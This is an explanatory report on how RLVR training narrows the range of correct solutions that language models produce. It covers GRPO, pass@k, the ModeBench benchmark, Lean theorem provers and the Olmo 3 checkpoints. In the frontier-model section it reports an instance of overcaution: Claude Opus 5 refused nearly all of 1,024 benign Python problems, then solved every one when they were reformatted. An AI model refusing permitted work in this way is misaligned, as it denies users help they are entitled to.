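# How reinforcement learning narrows what language models write in programming and mathematics, and what this does to novelty

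## Training language models on checkable problems

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a problem several times, a program called a *verifier* marks each attempt right or wrong, and training then makes the right attempts more probable. Developers use RLVR mostly for mathematics and programming, because answers in those fields are easy to check automatically. A verifier can compare a final number with the known answer, run code against unit tests, or pass a formal proof to a proof checker.

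RLVR makes a model far more likely to be right on a single attempt. But many problems have more than one correct solution, and after training the model often gives fewer of them than before, sometimes the same one nearly every time. Papers call this diversity collapse, mode collapse or sharpening, and this report uses *narrowing* for all three. How much it matters depends on what has narrowed, and papers do not always distinguish between the kinds of narrowing.

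### A model is a distribution over outputs

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far, and a sampling program picks one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of the chosen tokens. For any fixed prompt, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over complete outputs, called the *policy* in reinforcement learning. Each time the model is given the same prompt, its output is a new sample from this distribution.

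*Temperature* is a dial on the sampling program. Setting it to T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales so that the total is 1 again. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. At T = 0.5 they become about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and at T = 2 about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. *Entropy* puts a number on the spread:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.35 at T = 0.5, 0.80 at T = 1 and 1.02 at T = 2. Entropy is zero when one choice is certain.

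Raising the temperature adds little variety when a model already puts nearly all its probability on one token. If one token has a probability of 0.9999 and its only rival has 0.0001, doubling the temperature raises the rival to about 1%. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an overview on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, calls temperature useless after training on human preferences. That slightly overstates the problem, since the rival's probability rose a hundredfold, but the concern is justified.

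Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. That text contains many people's ways of doing things, including wrong ways, so the resulting *base model* has a wide distribution of outputs and often rambles or ignores the requested format. The usual next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model to imitate worked examples. This teaches it what an answer should look like and, if it goes on long enough, makes the alternatives unlikely. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compares three checkpoints with progressively more SFT. Their token entropy was 0.281, 0.184 and 0.024, so even before reinforcement learning, the last one put almost all the probability on a single token at nearly every step.

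Many developers then add a round of preference tuning, often by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse outputs. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows two lines of models, Think and Instruct, through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. The Think line lost most of its variety in SFT and the Instruct line in DPO. RLVR reduced Instruct's variety further, while Think's had already reached its minimum. A study that finds little narrowing from RLVR may therefore have started with a model whose outputs already varied little.

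### One training step

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) coined the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) in *Tülu 3*. Until then, reinforcement learning for language models had mostly meant reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of outputs, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained on the reward model's scores. Lambert and colleagues replaced the reward model with a verification function and ran RLVR as the final stage, after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference tuning, on roughly 30,000 prompts. Adding the reward model's score to the verifier's gave worse results.

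They updated the policy with an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which needs another network to predict how well the policy should do. Most RLVR systems instead use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025). *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced GRPO, which replaces the predicting network with the average score of several attempts at the same problem.

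A step begins with a prompt. The current policy writes a group of complete outputs, or *rollouts*, for it. Groups of eight or sixteen are common, though DeepSeek used 64. The verifier gives each rollout a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. Each rollout then gets an *advantage*, which measures how much better it did than its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two rollouts out of eight are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. (Code that computes the standard deviation with n − 1 in the denominator gives 1.62 and −0.54.) Correct rollouts get a larger advantage when they are rarer. Each would get 2.65 if only one of the eight were correct, and 0.38 if seven were.

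Both correct rollouts get 1.73 whether they follow the same method or two quite different ones, because the formula has no term for the method used. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) write that a solution earns the same reward even when it is "the thousandth copy of a familiar answer".

The update applies a rollout's advantage to every token in it. A gradient step raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in rollouts with negative advantage. GRPO limits the size of this change by clipping. It divides a token's new probability by its probability when the policy generated the rollout, and stops pushing the token's probability further once this ratio has moved too far in the intended direction. A typical limit is about 20%, according to Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons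 from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. A second limit, the *KL penalty*, penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the model it started as. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty, and DeepSeek set it to 0.04. With the penalty in place, the optimal policy is the reference model with its output probabilities reweighted by reward. Some recipes leave the penalty out.

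The updated policy then writes the next rollouts, so the training is *on-policy*, meaning that the model learns only from outputs it has just produced. The clip allows for slightly outdated rollouts, but Verma warns that rollouts from a much older version of the policy corrupt the signal without raising any error. Writing rollouts is by far the slowest part of the loop, which is one reason not to make groups very large.

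### Groups that teach nothing

If all eight rollouts are correct, every reward equals the mean of 1, so every advantage is zero. The advantages are also zero if all eight are wrong. (The standard deviation is zero in both cases, so practical code adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The prompt then contributes no gradient. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls such groups "silent groups" and notes that they are most common on very easy and very hard prompts.

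How frequent is simple to work out. If the policy solves a prompt with probability p per attempt, a group of G rollouts is unanimous with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With eight rollouts, this probability is under 1% when p is 0.5, 66% when p is 0.95, and 85% when p is 0.02. Larger groups help with hard prompts, and with 64 rollouts the last figure falls to 27%. But a prompt that the policy almost never solves gives no training signal at any practical group size. Verma reports a first run in which the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps because the model could not yet do the task, so the verifier had no successes to distinguish from failures.

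Training itself also produces groups that contribute no gradient, because as the policy improves, prompts that used to produce mixed groups start to produce all-correct ones. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, reports that the number of such prompts kept rising through the run. The system samples more prompts than it needs and discards those whose rollouts all score alike, so that every group left in the batch is mixed and contributes to the gradient. The model can learn from the discarded hard prompts only if a later group contains a correct rollout.

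### Counting success over many attempts

Accuracy on one attempt is the most familiar score. *Pass@k* is more forgiving. It counts a problem as solved if at least one of k sampled attempts is correct, and reports the share of problems solved. If the model solves problem i with probability $p_i$ per attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = \text{average over } i \text{ of } \left[1 - (1-p_i)^k\right]$$

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the measure its current form. They tested Codex, a model fine-tuned on public code, on 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. For one problem shown in the paper, each sample had a 0.005 chance of success, so 100 independent samples would include a correct solution about 39% of the time.

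Nobody knows the true $p_i$, and plugging the observed success rate into the formula gives an answer that is too low on average, because the curve bends. Chen and colleagues instead drew n samples per problem (200 in their case), counted the c correct ones, and calculated the chance that a random subset of k would include at least one of those:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

They also found that the best temperature depends on k. For one mid-sized model it was 0.2 at k = 1 and 0.8 at k = 100. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, which helps when only one of many has to succeed.

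Which of two models is better can also depend on k. For example, model A might solve every problem with probability 0.02 per attempt, while model B solves half the problems with probability 0.6 per attempt and never solves the other half.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 30% |
| 10 | 18% | 50% |
| 34 | 49.7% | 50% |
| 35 | 50.7% | 50% |
| 100 | 87% | 50% |
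| 256 | 99% | 50% |

At k = 1, model B is fifteen times better. From 35 attempts on, A is ahead, and B can never catch up because it cannot solve half the problems. B is therefore the better choice for someone who wants one answer from a chatbot, and A for someone with a verifier and a large computing budget. The three SFT checkpoints from *When RL Fails after SFT* show a mild case of this in real models. Between the second and the third, accuracy on a set of 500 competition problems rose from 15.2% to 15.8%, while pass@k at the larger k fell from 30.5% to 27.0%. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported such a crossing between base models and their RLVR-trained versions, and a long argument followed.

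Pass@k is less reliable in mathematics because the verifier usually checks only the final answer, and over hundreds of attempts a model may reach the right number by bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked for this by hand on school word problems that a model got right less than 5% of the time. Of 25 such problems that the base model had solved, 24 had at least one attempt with sound reasoning, and the figure for the trained model was 23 of 25, so guessing was a minor problem there. On a small set of harder competition problems the proportions were lower, at 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained one. Programming mostly avoids this problem because it is very hard to pass a full set of unit tests by luck.

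### Three different questions

A claim that training has "reduced diversity" or "produced nothing new" could be an answer to any of these:

- How many different correct solutions does the model give to one problem?
- Which problems can it solve at all?
- Is a result new to human knowledge?

Counting different solutions requires a rule for when two correct outputs are the same. For example, two programs might count as the same if they differ only in variable names. Each class of equivalent correct outputs is a *solution mode*. The number of distinct correct solutions a model produces in a fixed number of attempts is a misleading measure of diversity, because it also depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a problem has four solution modes. Model X is right 10% of the time and spreads its correct answers evenly over all four. Model Y is right 90% of the time, but 97% of its correct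 answers are in one mode, with 1% in each of the others. Over eight attempts, X will produce 0.73 distinct correct solutions on average and Y will produce 1.21, even though Y's correct answers are less varied.

For this reason, d'Aliberti and colleagues separate the chance of being right from how correct answers are divided among the modes. They measure the division by the probability that two correct answers to the same problem belong to different modes, which is 0.75 for X and 0.06 for Y. Pass@k depends only on the chance of being right, so it cannot show this difference.

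Pass@k is better suited to measuring which problems a model can solve, its *solvable set*. This set depends on the number of attempts allowed. Yue and colleagues point out that with an astronomically large k, even tokens picked uniformly at random would eventually produce a correct solution to any problem. A model can also solve every problem without any variety, by giving one memorised, correct solution to each. But losing variety can shrink the solvable set. If training settles on a method that works for most problems, the model may no longer solve those that need a different method.

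When Yue and colleagues ask whether RLVR produces "novel" reasoning, they mean reasoning that the base model would not have produced, and they test this largely by comparing the sets of problems that the base and trained models can solve. This differs from novelty to human knowledge. A proof that is new to mathematicians can still be within the base model's range, even if it appears only once in a million samples, and a proof far outside that range can already be in a textbook. Novelty to human knowledge also doesn't require variety, since one correct proof of an open conjecture is enough. An ordinary verifier only checks whether a proof is correct, so someone still has to search the literature to find out whether it is new.

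### Signs of narrowing before RLVR

Narrowing predates training with verifiers. Studies from 2021 and 2022 found less varied outputs after RLHF in particular settings. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues made a fuller comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, first by SFT and then by RLHF, and drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at temperature 1. The RLHF model's summaries were much more alike in wording than the SFT model's, and also in meaning, as measured by a sentence-embedding model. But a third measure, based on whether outputs contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference, and neither did early tests on instruction following. A stronger KL penalty reduced variety further, although it should have kept the policy closer to the more varied SFT model.

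*DeepSeekMath* reported something similar in mathematics in early 2024. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 82.9% to 88.2%, and on the harder competition set MATH from 46.8% to 51.7%. When the model answered each question many times, its most common answer was correct more often than before the training, but pass@k did not change. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that the training had made correct answers the model could already give more dominant, without much "enhancement of fundamental capabilities". The rewards came from a learned model whose training data was based on whether answers were correct, so this was not quite RLVR. The researchers also thought that harder or less familiar questions and better exploration might change the result, since they had used only questions from the earlier fine-tuning stage and a plain sampling method.

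## How many different correct solutions trained models give

Comparing wording is the simplest way to measure variety, but it is unreliable. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* scored outputs by how many different short runs of words they contained and by how far apart their meanings were according to a sentence-embedding model. On a story-writing task, the Think models' word score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 over post-training, while their meaning score fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The trained models used more varied language to write stories that were more alike. Embeddings also miss some similarities. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* reports that stories still converged on the same emotional arcs and types of opening after training methods designed to preserve diversity.

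Differences in text are also a poor measure of how much two programs differ. Renaming every variable changes a lot of text but leaves the algorithm the same, while changing one line can replace the algorithm. A second language model can sort programs by approach, but this takes extra compute for every output, and the number of approaches counted depends on which model is used.

### Naming a solution by running it

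d'Aliberti and colleagues chose problems for which a program can do the sorting. In their benchmark, ModeBench (October 2026), the verifier runs or checks each output and returns either "wrong" or the name of the solution mode it found. There are five kinds of problem, which the benchmark calls domains:

| Domain | Task | Two correct answers are the same if | Known modes per problem (average, easiest level) |
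|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Fill in missing colours so that no edge joins two vertices of one colour | every vertex has the same colour | 6.3 |
| Countdown | Reach a target number using each given number once | the expressions match, ignoring the order within a sum or product | 4.5 |
| Python factors | Write a one-line function that returns a divisor of each of four numbers | the functions return the same four divisors | 229 |
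| MathIR | Solve a linear equation by choosing operations from a menu | the equation passes through the same intermediate forms | 5 |
| PantryPlan | Choose ingredients that meet a set of nutritional limits | they use the same ingredients | 18 |

What counts as a different solution therefore varies by task. In Countdown and MathIR it is a different route to the same answer, and in graph colouring and PantryPlan it is a different answer. In the Python problems it is a function that returns different outputs. One problem asks for a divisor of each of 18, 82, 91 and 93, excluding 1 and the number itself. There are four choices for 18 and two for each of the others, which makes 32 modes. A function that tries 2, then 3, then 7 returns 2, 2, 7 and 3. Trying 3 before 2 changes the first result to 3, which counts as a new mode, although few programmers would call it a new idea. Two different algorithms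 that return the same divisors count as one mode. The Python figures below are therefore best read as a measure of how varied the functions' outputs are, and are little guide to how many algorithms a model knows.

d'Aliberti and colleagues call the chance that two correct answers belong to different modes *pairwise correct-mode diversity* (PCMD). If $q_c$ is the share of correct answers that fall in mode c, then

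$$\text{PCMD} = 1 - \sum_c q_c^2$$

One of the graph problems has six vertices, three already coloured, and four valid ways to colour the rest. A model that used all four equally often would have a PCMD of 1 − 4 × 0.25², or 0.75. If it gave one colouring 70% of the time and each of the others 10%, the PCMD would be 1 − (0.49 + 0.03), or 0.48. Dividing 1 by (1 − PCMD) gives the *effective number of modes*, which is 4 in the first case and about 1.9 in the second.

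The shares are unknown, so the benchmark counts pairs of correct answers. Suppose that seven of eight attempts are correct, six with one colouring and one with another. The seven answers form 21 pairs, of which 15 match and 6 differ, so the estimate is 6/21, or 0.29. The average excludes problems with fewer than two correct answers, because they have no pairs. This slightly weakens before-and-after comparisons, because training changes which problems the average includes.

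### The same models before and after RLVR

d'Aliberti and colleagues trained three small models, with 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters, on 384 problems per domain and tested them on 128 others. Each run made eight passes through the training problems with 16 rollouts per prompt, and the team repeated most runs with five random seeds. They used GRPO and two relatives: Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division by the standard deviation, and MaxRL, which gives correct rollouts extra weight when they are rare.

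In Qwen2.5-3B, the largest of the three models, PCMD fell in 14 of 15 comparisons (three algorithms in each of five domains). The sharpest change was in Python, where the model solved 73 of the 128 test problems in more than one way before training and as few as 22 after training with Dr. GRPO. Averaged over the domains where PCMD could be measured both before and after training, it fell by 51–65% in the two larger models and by about 99% in the smallest.

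Accuracy often rose at the same time, sometimes by enough to increase the raw number of distinct solutions in eight attempts, even though each model's correct answers became more alike. To check that the result was not due to small samples, the team drew 64 new answers per problem in graph colouring and PantryPlan, and compared only problems with at least two correct answers both before and after training. Under Dr. GRPO, PCMD fell for all three models in both domains, with every seed.

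Before training, the smallest model wrote an average of 7.99 different texts in eight attempts at a Python problem. After training with Dr. GRPO, it wrote the same text in all eight attempts at every problem, in all five runs. One run's functions were correct for all 128 test problems, while another's were correct for only 17%.

The experiment used small models and artificial puzzles, and the prompts for most domains allowed only a final answer with no explanation, so it leaves out the long written reasoning that RLVR usually trains. Narrowing also varies by task. A 7-billion-parameter model trained once per domain with MaxRL finished with a PCMD of 0.001 on Countdown but 0.384 on PantryPlan. Still, each comparison is between the same model before and after training, so the experiment is good evidence that RLVR itself can cause narrowing, though it doesn't show how much RLVR narrows a large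 commercial model.

### Frontier models repeat themselves

d'Aliberti and colleagues also gave ModeBench's first three difficulty levels to seven commercial and open-weight models as their providers host them, with eight attempts per problem. The average PCMD ran from 0.142 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to 0.320 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, or between 1.17 and 1.47 effective modes. All seven were less varied on the third level than on the first.

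OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gives the clearest example. On the third level of graph colouring, it made eight attempts at each of 128 problems, and all 1,024 were correct. But the eight attempts at a problem produced only 1.16 distinct colourings on average, and 95.1% of pairs of attempts at the same problem matched. If the model had chosen uniformly at random among the valid colourings, about 19% of pairs would have matched.

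Eight attempts may be too few to show a model's full range, so the team also drew 512 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol for each of 32 problems per domain and level. In Python, the model produced an average of 3.75 of about 222 known modes per problem at the first level, 1.44 of 336 at the second and 1.34 of 355 at the third. That is under 2% at the first level and under 0.5% at the others. Errors explain little of the shortfall, since more than half of the model's Python attempts were correct at every level in the eight-attempt test. The odd Python rule explains more of it, because most of the known modes are arbitrary mixtures of divisors that a sensible programmer would have no reason to produce.

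In graph colouring, no valid colouring is obviously more natural than another, yet 512 attempts found only 1.7 to 2.6 different colourings per problem. In PantryPlan, they found 5 to 7 of the 16 or 17 ingredient sets, and increasing the attempts from 256 to 512 still added more than half a set per problem.

Models also differ in which solutions they give most often. For all 21 pairs of models, a set of four answers from each contained more modes than the two models' own sets of eight did on average. So the problems do not have a single obvious answer that every capable model finds first.

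This test cannot show that RLVR caused all this, because d'Aliberti and colleagues did not compare any of the seven models with its own base model. The companies have not released most of those base models. The closest comparison is with small open models, which differ from the hosted models in size, data and every stage of training. On the first three levels, the hosted models answered 99.1% of questions correctly, with a mean PCMD of 0.232. The most varied open model under 2 billion parameters answered 27.3% correctly, with a PCMD of 0.570.

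Some of the concentration comes from the wording of the team's prompts. The higher-level MathIR prompts included guidance on the order of operations, and GPT-5.6 Sol's PCMD on them was zero. With neutral wording, eight correct answers contained almost one more mode on average. Turning off explicit reasoning also changed PCMD, raising it from 0.154 to 0.364 for xAI's Grok 4.3 and lowering it from 0.226 to 0.145 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 refused 1,021 of 1,024 Python prompts at the second level, but answered every one correctly when the team put the same problems in a plainer format.

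### Opening moves in formal proofs

Formal proofs are a more natural setting than colouring puzzles, and their verifier is as strict as any. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, a proof is often a series of *tactics*, commands that each change what remains to be proved. For instance, `norm_num` does arithmetic, and `have` states an intermediate claim. *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (Burton, 2026) studied DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the 244 problems of miniF2F, a test set drawn mostly from school competitions.

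The model proved 38 theorems with 16 samples per theorem, 42 with 32, and still 42 with 64. Burton then recorded the first tactic of every attempt in the 64-sample run. For each of 120 theorems (49.2%), all 64 attempts began with the same tactic, and the median theorem had two different first tactics. Three tactics, `have`, `rw` and `norm_num`, began 65.3% of all attempts.

This measures something different from ModeBench. The model failed on 202 of the 244 theorems, so nearly all of the openings come from failed proofs, and their variety need not match that of the model's correct proofs. Burton's search stopped at the first success, and the 202 unsolved theorems, with 64 attempts each, account for 12,928 of the 13,159 attempts in the count. That leaves an average of between five and six attempts per solved theorem, and with so few attempts, a theorem is more likely to show only one opening.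 An opening tactic is also a coarse label, since two proofs that both begin with `have` can state different claims.

In a second, more informative experiment, Burton made the model start from a fixed list of 15 openings, one of them empty, and the number of theorems proved in 16 attempts rose from 38 to 55. The average gain over three random seeds was 12.3. Rewording the instructions in 16 ways left the total at 38, and adding meaningless comments cut it to 25, so varying the prompt was not enough by itself. Most of the net gain came from theorems that other provers found easy, and the model could finish these proofs once it was made to start differently than usual.

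Burton concludes that reinforcement learning caused the narrowing. The base model proved nothing at any number of samples, so reinforcement learning appears to have both created the model's ability and narrowed it. The developers' own results contradict the claim that it created the ability. *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren and colleagues, 2024) reports that the base model proves 29.7% of the problems in 128 attempts when the prompt includes three example proofs. A large round of supervised fine-tuning raised this to 50.4%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 51.6%. Most of the ability was therefore there before reinforcement learning began. The narrow openings may have been there too, but nobody has counted the fine-tuned model's openings.

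The plateau between 32 and 64 samples is also weak evidence. It comes from a single run, as Burton acknowledges. In Xin and colleagues' tests, the same doubling raised the score from 50.0% to 50.7%, a gain of fewer than two theorems, so a single run could easily show no gain. Their score kept rising after that, to 60.2% at about 100,000 samples. Burton got 17.2% from the same model at 32 samples, compared with their 50.0%. He used temperature 0.6 and a plain prompt, while they used temperature 1 and a prompt that asks for reasoning. The large gap suggests that Burton's settings suited the model poorly, and they may have made its output look narrower than it is.

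Goedel-Prover, which had supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning, also stopped improving, scoring 36.9% at both 16 and 32 samples. The list of openings reduced the number of theorems it proved by 10 on average. Burton reads this as a sign that only reinforcement learning drives a model away from useful openings, but concedes that a prover with a higher starting score has less to gain. Goedel-Prover is the only such model in the study, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

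### How much variety earlier stages remove

The developers of Olmo 3 released a checkpoint after every training stage, so researchers can measure how much variety is lost at each one. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* sampled 16 outputs per prompt from 13 of these 7-billion-parameter models on 15 tasks, including mathematics, code, summaries and stories. The table gives the average change in variety of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety. RL-Zero is a third line of models, which goes straight from the base model to RLVR.

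| Line | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Training data seems to strongly affect how much variety a model keeps. In SFT, the Think line trained on about 2.3 million worked examples written by only two other models. The Instruct line started from that narrow checkpoint and trained on examples from a wider range of sources. This restored a median of 40% of the variety lost in the first round, so later training can sometimes recover part of what an earlier stage removed.

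These averages understate how much variety RLVR removes in mathematics, because summaries and stories make up much of the 15-task average. On the GSM8K word problems, the RLVR stage of the Instruct line removed 37% of the base model's variety, the largest loss in any stage after SFT. The 93% for RL-Zero also needs a caveat, because RLVR had barely changed how well those models did the task. They scored between 49.8% and 61.0% on GSM8K, against about 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model, so the small change in their variety is unsurprising.

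Variety can also fall without the model losing any correct solutions. Wrong answers differ from one another, so a model's outputs become more alike if it stops making mistakes. To separate the two effects, the study measured variety among all outputs and then among correct ones only. On mathematics, 57–64% of the fall remained among the correct outputs. The figure was 38% on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and under 10% on HumanEval, Chen and colleagues' set of Python problems. By this measure, most of the variety lost in code came from wrong answers.

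The code figures are probably too low, because a model built to compare English sentences is poorly suited to comparing programs. The study's comparison of program structure found the Think model's correct HumanEval solutions fairly uniform. In mathematics, the study removed the reasoning and compared only the final write-ups, so two different lines of thought with similar write-ups would count as one. On this measure, the base model had 1.7 effective modes among its correct GSM8K answers, compared with 1.3 to 1.6 for the finished models. Much of the large drop in overall variety therefore amounts to a fairly small change among correct answers that were already similar.

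Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at SFT itself in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*. They trained Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter Google model, for ten passes over 30,000 reworded mathematics problems with solutions, and sampled 100 attempts at each GSM8K test problem at several points during training. The shares of distinct final answers and distinct sequences of arithmetic operations fell steadily, and the texts became more similar in meaning. By the end, the model put most of its probability on one chain of reasoning per problem. Accuracy on a single attempt kept rising, while pass@k for larger k peaked early and then declined.

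Their explanation is that success rates on individual problems drift towards 0 and 1. Suppose a model solves each of two problems half the time. Its average chance of solving a problem is 50% with one attempt and 94% with four. Now suppose training raises its success rate on the first problem to 100% but cuts it to 10% on the second, where the model now gives the same wrong answer nearly every time. The average rises to 55% with one attempt but drops to 67% with four.

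Reinforcement learning after this kind of SFT did not restore the variety. In tests with the smaller Qwen-2.5-0.5B, pass@k for larger k could keep falling, and *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, a workshop version of the work, states that it "fails to recover". Ten passes over the same examples is a lot, though, and the effect was milder in a more realistic run. When Dang and colleagues fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B for five passes on 114,000 varied reasoning examples, its diversity fell, but pass@k still rose, though more slowly.

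No single figure can therefore describe what RLVR takes away, since SFT may already have removed much of the variety.

### When repetition matters

Someone who asks for the solution to an equation wants one correct answer. They lose nothing if the model gives the same answer every time, and may prefer a predictable model. The same goes for a formal proof, since one that passes the checker is enough.

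With repeated sampling, however, variety helps on the problems that the model mostly fails, because there it has to try something other than its usual approach. Burton's list of openings worked for that reason. It helped the model prove theorems on which it had kept starting the same way and failing.

Majority voting, which takes the most common final answer from many attempts, also works less well when the attempts are alike. On a set of algebra problems, the Olmo study compared two models that were each right about 49% of the time. Voting over 16 attempts added 15 points for the RL-Zero model and 7 for a Think model with its reasoning switched off. The study attributes the larger gain to the greater variety of RL-Zero's correct solutions. That seems doubtful, because voting counts only final answers, regardless of how they were derived. Variety among the wrong answers should help instead,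 by keeping any one of them from winning.

Programs that search a tree of partial proofs need variety more directly, because they have little to explore if the model's proposed next steps all lead to the same place. Xin and colleagues built a search with a bonus for reaching new proof states. It raised their model's score from 60.2% to 62.7% with the same number of samples. Without the bonus, the search did about as well as ordinary sampling.

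Having few different solutions matters most in practice when a person wants to choose between designs, or when the requirements change after the model has answered. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested the second case by taking four correct answers to a problem and then withdrawing an option, such as one ingredient or one colour. They compared models trained with Dr. GRPO with models whose training also reused earlier solutions, a method they call replay. With replay, the chance that at least one of the four answers still worked was about 20 percentage points higher in graph colouring, 10 points higher in PantryPlan and 0.1 points higher in MathIR, where replay had added almost no variety. Replay also changes the model in other ways, so variety may not account for the whole gain. More modes don't guarantee better choices either, because the verifier in PantryPlan checks only whether a snack meets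 its nutritional limits, not whether people would want to eat it.

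## What the training objective asks for

The narrowing that d'Aliberti and colleagues measured has two possible sources. The highest-scoring policy may itself be narrow, in which case even perfect training would make a model less varied. Or the highest-scoring policy may be varied, and training may fail to reach it. A little algebra shows that when every correct answer earns the same reward, the highest-scoring policy's correct answers are as varied as the base model's.

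### Every mix of correct answers scores the same

Leave out the KL penalty for now. With a reward of 1 or 0, a policy's average reward on a prompt is its probability of being correct:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{y \text{ correct}} \pi(y)$$

Suppose a problem has two correct answers, and the base model gives one with probability 0.30, the other with probability 0.03, and a wrong answer with probability 0.67. A trained policy scores 1 whether it always gives the common answer, always gives the rare one, or tosses a coin between them. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves that every policy that gives only correct outputs gets the maximum score. Similarly, two policies that are right 60% of the time both score 0.6, however they divide that 60% between the two answers.

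*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) calls the objective degenerate because infinitely many policies are optimal and the reward doesn't favor one over another. GRPO has the same degeneracy, since all correct rollouts in a group get the same advantage. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) trained a Lean prover with a version of GRPO and no KL penalty. On the one theorem they examined closely, the prover wrote the same proof in all 16 attempts. If that proof is correct, the objective scores the 16 copies as highly as 16 different correct proofs. Without a KL penalty, the objective neither rewards nor discourages narrowing, so the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

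### What a KL penalty adds

The KL divergence measures how far the policy π has moved from the reference model:

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

It is zero when the two are identical. Training with the penalty maximises the average reward minus β times this quantity.

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one output to another must gain nothing. The derivative of the objective with respect to π(y) must therefore be the same number, c, for every output:

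$$R(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) = c$$

Solving for π(y) and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1 gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where Z is the rescaling constant. The result predates RLVR, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the same derivation in a few lines. Dividing the formula for one output by the formula for another removes Z:

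$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\, e^{(R(y_1)-R(y_2))/\beta}$$

If both outputs are correct and earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference model for any β.

GRPO trains on standardised advantages instead of raw rewards, but with 0-or-1 rewards this changes only the strength of the penalty. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that, without clipping, the best policy at each step is still the reference model with the probabilities of all correct outputs multiplied by one factor and those of all wrong outputs by another. If the previous policy was right with probability p, dividing by the standard deviation has the same effect as lowering β to β√(p(1 − p)), which is at most β/2.

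### The filtered model

If the reference model is the base model in the example, the formula gives these probabilities:

| β | Common correct answer | Rare correct answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.300 | 0.030 | 0.670 |
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.052 | 0.428 |
| 0.5 | 0.713 | 0.071 | 0.216 |
| 0.2 | 0.897 | 0.090 | 0.013 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.0001 |
| Limit as β falls to 0 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0 |

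As β falls, the probability of a wrong answer approaches zero, and the probabilities of the common and rare correct answers approach 0.30/0.33 and 0.03/0.33. The common answer is ten times as likely as the rare one in every row.

Dymetman calls the limit the *filtered model*, which is the base model conditioned on being correct. One can sample from it by running the base model repeatedly and discarding every output the verifier rejects. It has the smallest KL divergence from the base model of any policy that is never wrong. It keeps everything the verifier accepts, including right answers the model reached by bad reasoning.

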